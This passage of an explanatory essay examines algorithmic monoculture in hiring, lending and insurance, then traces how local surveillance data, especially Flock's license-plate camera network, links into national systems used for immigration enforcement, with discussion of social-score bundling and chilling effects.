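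In an invented example, two of three candidates are strong and one is weak. A firm's own evaluator ranks the weak candidate first in 20 percent of cases, second in 40 percent and last in 40 percent. The algorithm never ranks the weak candidate first, and ranks them second in 55 percent of cases and last in 45 percent. Both order the two strong candidates at random.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that picks first always gets a strong candidate. Its rival gets one only if the algorithm ranks the weak candidate last, which happens 45 percent of the time. Each firm is equally likely to pick first, so each has a (100 + 45) / 2 = 72.5 percent chance of a strong hire.

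If each firm uses its own evaluator, the firm that picks first gets a strong candidate 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent of the time it takes the weak one, and its rival is certain to get a strong one. If the first firm takes a strong candidate, the rival has to choose between the weak candidate and the remaining strong one. The rival chooses wrongly if its evaluator ranked the weak candidate first (20 percent), or ranked the weak candidate second and the remaining strong one last (half of 40 percent), so it chooses correctly 60 percent of the time. The firm that picks second therefore gets a strong candidate 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 percent of the time, and each firm's overall chance is (80 + 68) / 2 = 74 percent.

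The same reasoning gives each firm's chance of a strong hire when the firms choose differently. Each cell of the table lists firm A's chance first and firm B's second.

| | B uses its own evaluator | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses its own evaluator** | 74%, 74% | 70%, 89% |
| **A uses the algorithm** | 89%, 70% | 72.5%, 72.5% |

Firms A and B each do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up with worse hires than if neither had. This is another prisoner's dilemma. The algorithm is better at finding the best candidate, but when both firms use it, nobody takes an independent second look at the candidates who remain. A firm's accuracy also hurts its rival, because the weak candidates it avoids are left for the other firm.

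Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own evaluators and has this effect. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when its rival is less accurate. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions. Another never meets the first, and in that model sharing a ranking makes no difference. But a sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves everyone better off. If the algorithm in the example ranked the weak candidate last 60 percent of the time, each firm would have an 80 percent chance of hiring a strong candidate.

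The losses also tend to be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the hires fell by about 4 percent, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analysed a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But Kleinberg and Raghavan measured welfare by the quality of the people firms hire, which leaves out the effects on people no firm hires.

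### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence on those people comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

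Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. On average, the model did not recommend 41.8 percent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues count these applicants as rejected. They did not see employers' final decisions, but a position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to reconsider people the model had not recommended.

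Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent failed at all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4 percent failed at all ten, which is more than independent decisions would have produced. That 4 percent is only about 21 people, because 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. But the excess appeared at every number of applications the researchers tested, including four, the number to which 35,712 people applied.

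One likely reason is that pymetrics kept each person's results for 330 days and reused them, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. If someone played badly because a baby had kept her awake, the same results would be used in every application she made during that time. Each position's model could weight her results differently, but models with similar weightings would tend to reject the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a more general "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that different systems built from the same parts tend to exclude the same people.

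The study provides less evidence about what happens when employers use an identical model. Forty-two models served more than one employer, but very few applicants were scored by the same model at two of them. The excess therefore comes mostly from different models built by the same vendor. If many employers had used a single model with a single cut-off, systemic rejection would probably have been more common.

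Bommasani and colleagues also found racial disparities that did not show in the combined figures. American regulators may investigate hiring for a job if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, which is within that limit. But when the researchers examined each position separately, about 11 percent of positions breached the limit for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. These figures cover only the minority of applicants who reported their race.

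### What independent decisions would have produced

Raising the average rejection rate to the tenth power is the wrong way to judge the 4 percent, even if every decision was independent, because some positions reject far more people than others. The result, 0.418^10 or about 0.016 percent, makes the true figure look about 250 times too high.

Suppose half of the applicants each apply to ten positions that reject 20 percent of people, and the other half to ten that reject 64 percent. The average rejection rate is 42 percent. If every position rejected people at that rate, about 0.017 percent of applicants (0.42^10) would be rejected everywhere. But in the group that chose harder positions, about 1.15 percent (0.64^10) will be rejected everywhere. Almost nobody in the other group will, so the overall rate is about 0.58 percent. That is more than 30 times as high, even though no two employers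 shared data, scores or algorithms.

Bommasani and colleagues avoid this mistake by using the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. For each person who applied to ten positions, they multiply the ten rates, then average the products across all such people. The average is how often ten different people, one drawn at random from each position's applicants, would all be rejected.

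Their baseline still treats the applicants to a position as interchangeable. If some people really are worse candidates, even employers who share nothing will tend to reject the same ones. For example, ten separate interviewers would all turn away an applicant who insulted them.

As a check, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. There, systemic rejection was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be distinctive to centralised screening. But Kline's team made the applicants about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that could have led employers to agree. Real applicants to the same companies might have shown an excess too. The pymetrics data contain no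 independent measure of applicants' quality, so we can't tell how much of the excess came from the vendor's methods and how much from differences in the applicants' quality.

The researchers could, however, find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939 people. Every person got recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11 percent of them.

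Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then randomly sampled models that each person might plausibly have encountered, based on where similar applicants had applied. It took 25 applications for the systemic rejection rate to fall below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. These applicants could therefore eventually have been recommended, but some would have needed far more applications, and a recommendation would only have got their application to a human recruiter. They could also have applied to employers that didn't use pymetrics.

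### Whether monoculture excludes more people

Manish Raghavan, who also co-wrote the two-firm model, and Brian Hedden argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) that critics of shared algorithms are wrong to focus on who gets past screening, because getting past it is often worth little to someone who doesn't then get the job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill them all, ten people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm, though sharing one changes who those ten are.

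Their example has three candidates, here called Ann, Ben and Cara, and two firms that each hire one person. Firm 1 picks first. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms in advance, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, six rankings are possible, and Cara ends up without a job in the two that put her last, a one in three chance.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. Cara misses out if Firm 1 hires Ann and Firm 2 prefers Ben to Cara. Ann is first in two of Firm 1's six possible rankings, and Ben is above Cara in three of Firm 2's six, so this happens in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. Cara also misses out if Firm 1 hires Ben and Firm 2 prefers Ann to her, which happens in another six pairs. She therefore misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, or one in three again.

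Separate rankings can exclude people whom no one ranks last. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates Ann, Cara, Ben, Firm 2 ranks them Ben, Cara, Ann, and each firm hires only its first choice, then neither hires Cara, although both rank her second.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* counts recommendations, while Hedden and Raghavan count jobs, so both can be right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this choice of measure matters. The researchers had 20 language models rate real résumés, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent (0.75^20) if the firms had ranked applicants at random. But when each firm had one job to fill, the applicants who found work were more likely to get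 a firm they liked if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants then had several offers to choose from.

Buying from different vendors may not produce much variety either. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even if different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so these numbers may not hold for current ones.

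Hedden and Raghavan's argument assumes that employers fill their jobs, but employers that share a ranking may all pursue the same people. Suppose ten firms each have time for one interview. If they all interview the top candidate, they can make at most one hire between them. If they interview ten different people who each have an 80 percent chance of passing, they can make eight hires on average.

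*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) found that firms can largely avoid this problem if they steer away from candidates others are pursuing. The number of hires then comes close to the best possible when there are many firms that can each interview only a few people. But a firm usually can't tell from its own hiring records which candidates are in demand, so whoever runs the shared platform would have to tell it. Firms with vacancies can also try again. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found an extreme consensus on the first day of a simulated freight market in which AI agents made the decisions. In a simulation where prices and capacity could respond, whether the consensus lasted depended on the market's institutions.

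Even if the number of people without a job stays the same, it matters whether they are the same people each year. Suppose a third of candidates miss out every year. If chance decides who they are, about 0.4 percent will miss out five years in a row, but if the ranking never changes, the same third will. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new information, such as a recent qualification, and that separate algorithms can also exclude the same people repeatedly. Their reply is reasonable for hiring in general, but less so where employers rely on old records. Joan's missed payments will stay on her credit report for seven years, whatever she does in the meantime.

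### Bank accounts, loans and insurance

The fixed-number argument works only if refusing one person leaves a place for another. Rented housing largely meets this condition, because when a landlord turns Joan away, somebody else gets the flat. A landlord whose flat stays empty may also lower his standards.

According to the Congressional Research Service, banks typically buy a report from a specialised agency when somebody applies for a checking account, partly to see whether another bank has closed the person's account over unpaid fees. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same ten banks, and each bank refuses 10 percent of them. If the banks decide independently, almost certainly everyone will get an account somewhere. If they all use the same report and the same cut-off, 100 people will have no account, and nobody else will gain one as a result.

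Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing an algorithm excludes more people if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. They set this case aside for hiring because they see no reason to expect more jobs when firms use separate algorithms. But banks can open more accounts when they don't share reports, so shared reports could add to the exclusion that de-risking causes. The effect is weaker if banks respond to a bad report by offering a prepaid card or a checking account with fewer privileges, as some do.

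Lending is harder to classify. Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to it because creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This may be true of a small lender with a fixed fund. But the lenders in the earlier example refused any group in which more than about 13 percent would default, because lending to such a group loses money. A lender with money left over will not lend it at an expected loss when it can buy government bonds instead. If all lenders wrongly score Joan below the cut-off, there will probably be one fewer borrower. But without shared records, lenders might make fewer loans overall, because they would have to treat every stranger as a risk.

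Insurers often charge risky customers more instead of refusing them, so sharing a formula mainly affects the price. Suppose three insurers with separate formulas quote Joan $1,800, $2,400 and $3,000 a year, and she takes the cheapest. If all three used one formula that produced the average of those quotes, she would pay $2,400, or $600 more. The benefit of separate formulas may shrink over time, because an insurer that attracts customers by underestimating their risk will eventually raise its prices. American insurers' formulas differ, even though they draw on the same kind of credit history, so Joan can still save money by shopping around.

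### The loss of varied information

Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection to monoculture more convincing: it wastes information. Firms that assess candidates separately have more information between them than a single algorithm of the same quality provides. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, separate algorithms led to better hires than one shared algorithm that was equally accurate. But a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate assessments did better still. They doubt that this is always practical, since someone would have to collect every firm's assessments, which might not be worth it.

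Monoculture can also prevent institutions from discovering their mistakes. A lender that refuses Joan never learns whether she would have repaid. Another lender may take the risk and find out if it uses a different method, but none will if they all use the same score.

Suppose 8 percent of recent immigrants with no credit history default, which makes them a profitable group for the lenders above. Those lenders don't know this, so they test the group with five loans and stop lending to it for good if the default rate in the test exceeds 13 percent. A single default is enough to exceed that limit, and the chance of at least one is 34 percent. If all lenders rely on one shared test, this is also the chance that nobody will lend to these immigrants again. If five lenders each run their own test, the chance that all five stop is 0.34^5, or about 0.5 percent.

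Now suppose the five lenders pool their 25 loans and decide together. They stop if four or more borrowers default, which has about a 14 percent chance. Each lender is then more likely to make the right decision than if it ran its own test, which would lead it to stop wrongly 34 percent of the time. But all five lenders are almost 30 times as likely to stop at once. An immigrant who needs only one loan might therefore prefer that lenders not pool their data, even though the lenders might reasonably want to.

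Hedden and Raghavan proved that when people repeatedly choose whichever of two options looks better so far, and do so for long enough, a group that shares all its information is more likely to misidentify the better option than several groups that don't. In hiring, firms can't all employ the same person, so they have to try a wider range of people. Even so, in the researchers' simulation of hiring, with 100 candidates over 200 rounds, separate firms made better hires and produced more information about who the best candidates were than firms that shared one set of initial information. Firms that pooled everyone's initial information made the best hires of all and produced about as much information as the separate firms.

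A shared system can keep learning if it sometimes accepts people it would normally reject. Hedden and Raghavan point out that most large online platforms already experiment in this way. Competitors also have a reason to look for people whose shared score is too low. A lender that read Joan's bank statements might see that she had always paid her rent on time, and profit from lending to her when nobody else would. This incentive disappears if assessing her costs more than the lender could earn from her, even if every lender suspects the score is wrong.

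## How local surveillance systems join into national ones

A lender that reads Joan Petrie's bank statements next to her credit report can tell that she probably overlooked a bill rather than ran out of money. Neither record shows this alone. Researchers call matching a person's records across datasets "linkage." It can help people like Joan, but it can also identify or locate people whom neither dataset would have exposed on its own.

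In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees. It had removed the names but left each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three facts alongside each voter's name. Six people on the list had Governor William Weld's birth date. Three were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so she could identify his medical records.

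Facts as ordinary as ZIP code, birth date and sex can identify people because there are so many possible birth dates. Suppose 25,000 people live in a ZIP code, half of them women, with ages spread evenly over 80 years. The 12,500 women are spread over about 29,200 possible birth dates, an average of 0.43 women per date. Each woman then has a chance of e^−0.43, or about 65 percent, of being the only one there with her birth date. Sweeney estimated that the three facts together single out 87 percent of Americans, and the computer scientist Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63 percent.

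Linking records can also show where people are. A roadside camera that reads licence plates might record that a car passed a clinic at ten past two, but not who owns it. The owner's name and address are in the state's vehicle register, which doesn't track movements. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR), describes how agencies in Washington state can use both. Each source is more useful to the police when they have the other, because together they show whose car was near the clinic.

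The same is true of cameras in different places. If the police in each of ten towns can search the other nine towns' cameras, there are 10 × 9 = 90 connections. With 100 towns there are 9,900, or 110 times as many. Most of these connections are of little use, because a car stolen in Ohio seldom turns up in Oregon. But the hundredth town to join pays only for its own network and can search 99 others.

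Linkage encourages function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the original one, because data that one organisation collected may be more useful to another. The second organisation can get the data through a sharing agreement or from a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. Governments can also buy this data.

### Driving data sold to insurers

Drivers can decline the monitoring devices that car insurers offer, but Kenn Dahl, who leased a Chevrolet Bolt near Seattle, did not realise that anyone was passing on his driving data. After his insurance premium rose by 21 percent in 2022, he asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in March 2024 that the file ran to 258 pages and listed 640 trips that he or his wife had taken in six months. For each trip it gave the times, the distance and any speeding, hard braking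 or sharp acceleration. The data came from General Motors (GM), which made the car.

The Federal Trade Commission alleged that GM used a misleading process to enrol drivers in Smart Driver, a feature it presented as a way for people to assess their own driving. GM also collected some cars' precise location as often as every three seconds. It sold data to companies that compile reports on consumers, and insurers used those reports to set prices or refuse cover.

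GM ended these sales soon after Hill's article. The FTC announced a settlement in January 2025 and made it final in January 2026. The settlement bars GM for five years from giving drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' explicit consent before collecting such data, with a few exceptions such as emergencies. GM paid no fine to the FTC, and the order doesn't bind other carmakers.

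Carmakers sold the data even when it earned them little. Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey found in 2024 that the broker Verisk had paid Honda $25,920 for data on 97,000 cars, about 26 cents each, and had paid Hyundai about 61 cents per car. If the data raised a driver's $1,500 annual premium by 21 percent, she would pay $315 more a year, over 500 times what Hyundai received per car. The same data may have lowered other drivers' premiums, so drivers as a group may have lost less than this example suggests. Carmakers had no financial reason to consider either the increases or the reductions.

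### Data the government buys

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But brokers sell similar data from phone apps, and some agencies have bought it without a warrant. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it bought.

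Personal data may pass through several companies before a government or its contractors buy it. In 2020 Joseph Cox reported in Motherboard, a technology news site, that the app Muslim Pro was sending its users' locations to a data broker, X-Mode. X-Mode's customers included contractors for the American military. Users had a good reason to share their location, because prayer times and the direction of Mecca depend on it. The app's owner and the broker each had a financial reason to pass the data on. The military could therefore learn where Muslims pray even if none of them intended it to.

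The government's internal rules did not reliably limit such purchases. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without following privacy policies. Two of them were Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants.

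### Cameras bought for local crime

Public records have revealed much more about sharing between police agencies, particularly through Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017. Its cameras photograph passing cars, and its software reads each car's plate and records details such as make, colour and any bumper stickers. Police can search these records or get an alert when a wanted car drives by. Jacobs's *A number of US cities are pulling the plug on Flock Safety's* gives an estimated cost of $2,500 a year per camera, plus installation, so a town can rent ten for far less than one police officer costs. Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce after many cities ditch* reports that in August 2026 the company had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, which scanned plates more than 20 billion times a month.

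404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* describes how Flock sold the cameras mainly to small towns, for problems such as car theft and missing people. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), each police department could then decide who else could search its data: no one, particular agencies, every agency in its state or within a certain distance, or police nationwide through a feature called National Lookup.

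UWCHR found that a police department joined National Lookup by ticking a single box. But 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool After ICE and Abortion Searches* reports that a department could use the tool to search other departments' cameras only if it shared its own data. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, Flock told Wyden that 75 percent of its police customers had enrolled.

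Ticking the box for national search made sense for a police chief because it gave her detectives thousands of extra networks to search at little or no cost to her department. The burden fell on the drivers whose movements became searchable, many of whom were only passing through and could not vote in her town. If she declined, her detectives lost the national search, and other departments could still record her residents whenever they drove elsewhere.

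The combined records are much more revealing than any one town's. In an Oklahoma case, a sheriff's deputy searched for a car with California plates in Flock and another plate-reading system, and got more than 50 sightings across several states over about a month. Hindustan Times' *Flock cameras and the Fourth Amendment* reports that in October 2026 federal judge Sara Hill ruled that the deputy had needed a warrant. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and some have reached the opposite conclusion.

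### How immigration agencies got access

Washington state restricts how far its police can help with civil immigration enforcement, but UWCHR found that immigration agencies still gained access to the state's license plate data. In 2025, at least eight local agencies shared their data directly with the Border Patrol. The Border Patrol also searched the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly agreed to this. UWCHR could not determine whether those departments had unknowingly given it access by joining National Lookup.

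Local officers could also search on a federal agency's behalf. Someone at the Yakima County sheriff's office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. A department could hardly keep track of everyone with such access. The police in Renton, near Seattle, had a list of 91 organisations that shared data with them, yet their searches covered as many as 6,511 networks.

Some cities did not know how widely they were sharing license plate records. KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026) reports that San Diego's records were open to federal and out-of-state agencies for months. The police chief called this "an honest miss" and said that nobody had used the records for immigration cases.

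Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that the company had federal contracts. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) acknowledged pilot programmes with CBP and another Homeland Security agency, and said the company had paused them. He admitted that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users, and promised to keep those users out of statewide and national searches.

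Local and state officers still ran searches on behalf of immigration agencies. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes searches by Florida's fish and wildlife agency that each covered more than 5,000 networks, as late as January 2026. Immigration agencies may not need anyone to run a search. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, reports that police across the country check passing cars against a watch list that targets immigrants on behalf of ICE.

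Officers label a small share of searches as immigration-related. The ACLU cites figures from Virginia, where outside agencies searched drivers' records over 7 million times in a year and labeled about 3,000 of those searches as immigration-related. The true number could be much higher, because officers enter the reason themselves and many enter something vague, such as "investigation".

### How much of this was planned

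Flock planned the national network. It created the national search, required departments to share their data to use it, and made joining as simple as ticking a box. Flock's CEO, Garrett Langley, called sharing "a local decision". Each department does choose its own settings, but Flock decided which settings to offer. The network is therefore at least vendor-enabled on the scale of design.

The camera network's use for immigration enforcement is harder to classify as planned or unplanned. Federal agencies deliberately sought the data, but there is little sign that anyone was planning a national system for finding immigrants when the first towns rented cameras to catch car thieves. By the time the agencies wanted such a system, towns had already paid for most of it. The lack of separate permissions for federal users could mean that Flock was careless or that it welcomed them, and the evidence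 doesn't show which.

Flock also worked on adding other kinds of data, and this linkage was deliberate, unlike the spread of immigration searches. 404 Media reported that the company was developing a product called Nova, which would combine plate records with data from brokers, people-search tools and data breaches so that police could use a plate to find a person. Flock later said that Nova would not supply data from breaches.

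### Benefits and misuse

Flock says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate to bipartisan*). The company cannot easily know how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. It has also claimed to be instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. 404 Media's *Researcher Who Oversaw Flock Surveillance Study Now Has Concerns About It* reports that Flock employees did the study behind that claim, and that one of the two academics who oversaw it later said he would have done it very differently.

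Two criminologists have since produced better evidence. They report in City Journal that plate readers were associated with an 11 percent fall in vehicle thefts. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) adds that the research covered 216 agencies and that the rate at which police solved vehicle thefts by arrest rose by 15.9 percent. With an 11 percent fall, a town with 200 car thefts a year could expect 22 fewer. If it rents ten cameras for $25,000, it pays about $1,100 for each theft prevented, which is less than most cars are worth. The cameras would be worse value if some of the thieves moved to the next town.

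But results vary. Fox 7 Austin's *City of Taylor terminates contract with Flock Safety* reports that police in Taylor, Texas, found their eight cameras much less useful than they had expected. Even if cameras prevent thefts, a town can get that benefit without sharing its data with the whole country. Cleveland renewed its contract but limited searches to its own police, according to UA.News' *At least 10 US government and police agencies restrict Flock*. The national search is more useful for finding missing people and suspects who flee across state lines.

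Flock also described one of the most controversial searches as a search for a missing person. A sheriff's office in Texas searched nationwide for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The search included cameras in Washington, a state that protects access to abortion. Flock said that the woman's family feared for her safety and that she was never under investigation, but UWCHR cites later reporting that law enforcement had considered charging her.

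Other searches had no plausible police purpose. Techdirt reports that a Florida officer looked up his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times in 2024. The *Washington Post* found nearly 50 officers who had been accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, many of them to track partners or relatives (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*). That is a small number for a system that thousands of agencies use, but it includes only people who were caught. Flock's records help to catch misuse. Savannah fired six police employees in August 2026 after the company's audit tool revealed improper searches.

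Honest mistakes also spread further through a shared network. In 2026 the Los Angeles police filed a faulty stolen-car report for a vehicle owned by the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and only they could correct it. Flock's system then flagged other company cars with similar plates, and police in Minnesota stopped a journalist who was test-driving one of them. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes the journalist, who says an officer told him that police were tracking four more such cars around the state that week.

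### Cities leave the network

Many cities dropped Flock in 2026. Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, counted 214 cities and counties that had left since 2021, TechSpot (2026) reported in late August. Of these, 165 had left in 2026, including 90 in August. By early December, the group's figure for 2026 had reached around 300, Engadget reports. That suggests about 135 departures since late August, or somewhat over 40 a month, about half August's rate.

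These numbers depend on what counts as leaving. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and contracts that cities chose not to renew. DeFlock, a group that maps the cameras, counted fewer, with 149 from January to August, according to Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts Has Quietly*. Oberlin, Ohio, left because the price went up, so not every departure was over privacy.

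Flock said in August that new city contracts were outnumbering non-renewals by about ten to one, but it didn't publish the figures. If its count of non-renewals was close to Secure Justice's 165, it would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months, which is a lot for a company with about 6,000 communities in total. Growth had slowed by December, when *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reported the second round of job cuts in two months. Flock had about 1,600 employees before October and will have fewer than 1,000 after these cuts. Three hundred departures would be only about 5 percent of its communities, so most of the network remains.

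In mid-2026 a majority of San Diego's city council voted to keep the cameras. It then emerged that police had used them in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously in November to withdraw its permission for the cameras. The police denied any misuse and said that the city's 500 cameras had helped solve 941 cases since 2023.

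Two Arizona towns left the network on the same day in August. Tempe, which leans Democratic, had found no misuse in its monthly audits, but its mayor said the risk was too great. Cave Creek, which leans Republican, objected to the network itself because it could not guarantee its residents' privacy once other agencies could search their data.

These towns could stop more easily than the two lenders in the earlier example. A lender that stops monitoring attracts its rival's worst customers, but a town that turns off its cameras loses no residents to its neighbours, although car theft might rise a little. Voters can also punish a council, while most drivers monitored by a lender or insurer have no say in how it is run. As towns leave, those that remain have less to search. If 300 out of 6,000 equal networks left and nobody replaced them, the number of connections would fall by almost 10 percent.

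### What happens to the data and the cameras

Leaving does not delete data that others already have. In Tempe, Gioino reports, the system automatically deletes the remaining records unless they belong to an open case. But UWCHR notes that each agency decides how long to keep the results of its own searches. A sheriff in another state who looked up a Tempe driver in July could still have the results. In August, Flock cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, which limits how far back a new search can go.

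Even the cameras could be hard to remove, because Flock owns them. In Dayton, Minnesota, a camera went back into service without the city's permission after police took it down, as Jalopnik's *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service After* (2026) reports. Crews in Henrico County, Virginia, removed more than 120 cameras themselves after officials said Flock had failed to do so, according to TechRadar's *Work crews remove 120 defunct Flock cameras in US county after company*.

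Some places that dropped Flock only changed suppliers. *Flock off, Axon on* (2026), from the conservative news outlet The Blaze, reports that Denver replaced 110 Flock cameras with 50 from Axon, a company that already sold equipment to many police forces. Douglas County, Colorado, signed a ten-year, $23 million contract with Axon. Other cities were considering Motorola, which owns a plate database that ICE began paying to search in 2018. So fewer cities stopped recording plates than dropped Flock. Tempe, however, said it would not look for a replacement.

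States also limited the network. Flock removed California, Illinois and Virginia from National Lookup in 2025, after reports that searches there broke state laws. In 2026 Florida banned plate readers on state highways, and Texas suspended state funding for Flock.

### When one score covers everything

Joined data may also change what people do before anyone acts on the data. *Digital Dystopia* (2021), by the economist Jean Tirole, models one way this could happen. Suppose a government wants political loyalty, but most people choose tenants and business partners for their honesty and don't care about their politics. A public score for loyalty alone would have little effect. Tirole showed that the government can do better by combining loyalty and honesty in a single score, which is called bundling. People who want a reputation for honesty then have to be loyal as well.

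For example, suppose Maria and Nina each value a reputation for honesty at $100 a month, and behaving honestly costs each of them $40. Both dislike the government, and keeping quiet about that would cost Maria the equivalent of $30 a month and Nina $80. If the government publishes a score for honesty alone, both behave honestly, gain $60 each and speak freely.

The government then replaces it with a score that is good only for people who are both honest and loyal. The table shows what each woman gains from each choice.

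| | Honest and outspoken | Honest and quiet | Dishonest and outspoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maria** | −$40 | $30 | $0 |
| **Nina** | −$40 | −$20 | $0 |

The government has silenced Maria, but it may have made Nina less honest. Nina keeps speaking out and will get a bad score even if she is honest, so she no longer has a financial reason to be, though her conscience may still keep her honest.

The score influences Maria only if people who see a bad score assume she is dishonest. If many honest people refused to conform, a landlord would learn little from a bad score and might ignore it. A landlord who had known her for years would not need the score. Tirole therefore found that bundling works best where people are politically docile and have weak ties to one another. He also considered a score that could fall because of who a person's friends are. This strengthens control but gives people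 a reason to drop friends who dissent.

In Tirole's model, somebody deliberately combines the information, though it can be a private platform or a democratic majority rather than an autocrat. Linking databases could produce a weaker version of the same effect by accident. A lender's software might find that people who regularly drive to a certain part of town default more often, and lower the credit scores of everyone who goes there, including people attending political meetings. Some of them might stop going if they noticed. But landlords and lenders can't look people up in Flock's police network, so the network would have to change drivers' behaviour mainly through fear of the authorities.

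### Evidence on chilling effects

Drivers have some reason for that fear. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) mentions an analysis that found many police departments had searched Flock's network in connection with protests. TechSpot cites reports that federal agents used the cameras to identify people at a gun show. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up something lawful, such as attending a protest, because they fear how someone might use a record of it.

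The best-known evidence concerns reading habits. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively the US government was monitoring the internet. Jonathon Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as car bombs, before and after the news. Traffic fell abruptly, by roughly 20 to 30 percent, and then continued to decline. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for sensitive terms in 11 countries also fell relative to other searches.

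Neither study could show why people stopped looking. The Boston Marathon bombing had drawn attention to terrorism two months before Snowden's revelations, so fading interest may explain some of the fall. Penney compared the articles with less sensitive ones, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Both studies also measured the effect of sudden news about surveillance, and people may get used to a system that has been around for years or forget that it exists.

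Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied surveillance in East Germany by comparing places on either side of internal district borders, where the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited informers at different rates. People in areas with more informers trusted others less, even years after the regime had fallen. But the Stasi used neighbours and colleagues as spies and could ruin people's careers or imprison them, so its effects are a poor guide to the effects of roadside cameras.

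The 11 percent fall in vehicle thefts may be the clearest evidence that plate readers change behaviour. If thieves stayed away because they feared the cameras, the mechanism is the same as in a chilling effect, but it discouraged conduct that nearly everyone wants to discourage. The cameras record everyone who passes, so they cannot deter only thieves, though most drivers have much less to fear from them.

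San Diego residents spoke against the cameras for hours at a public meeting, and opponents elsewhere organised dozens of protests. But an immigrant who risks deportation is unlikely to speak at a council meeting or answer a researcher's survey. If she stops driving to church or to a clinic, her absence will be hard to measure.

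## When AI agents act for many institutions at once

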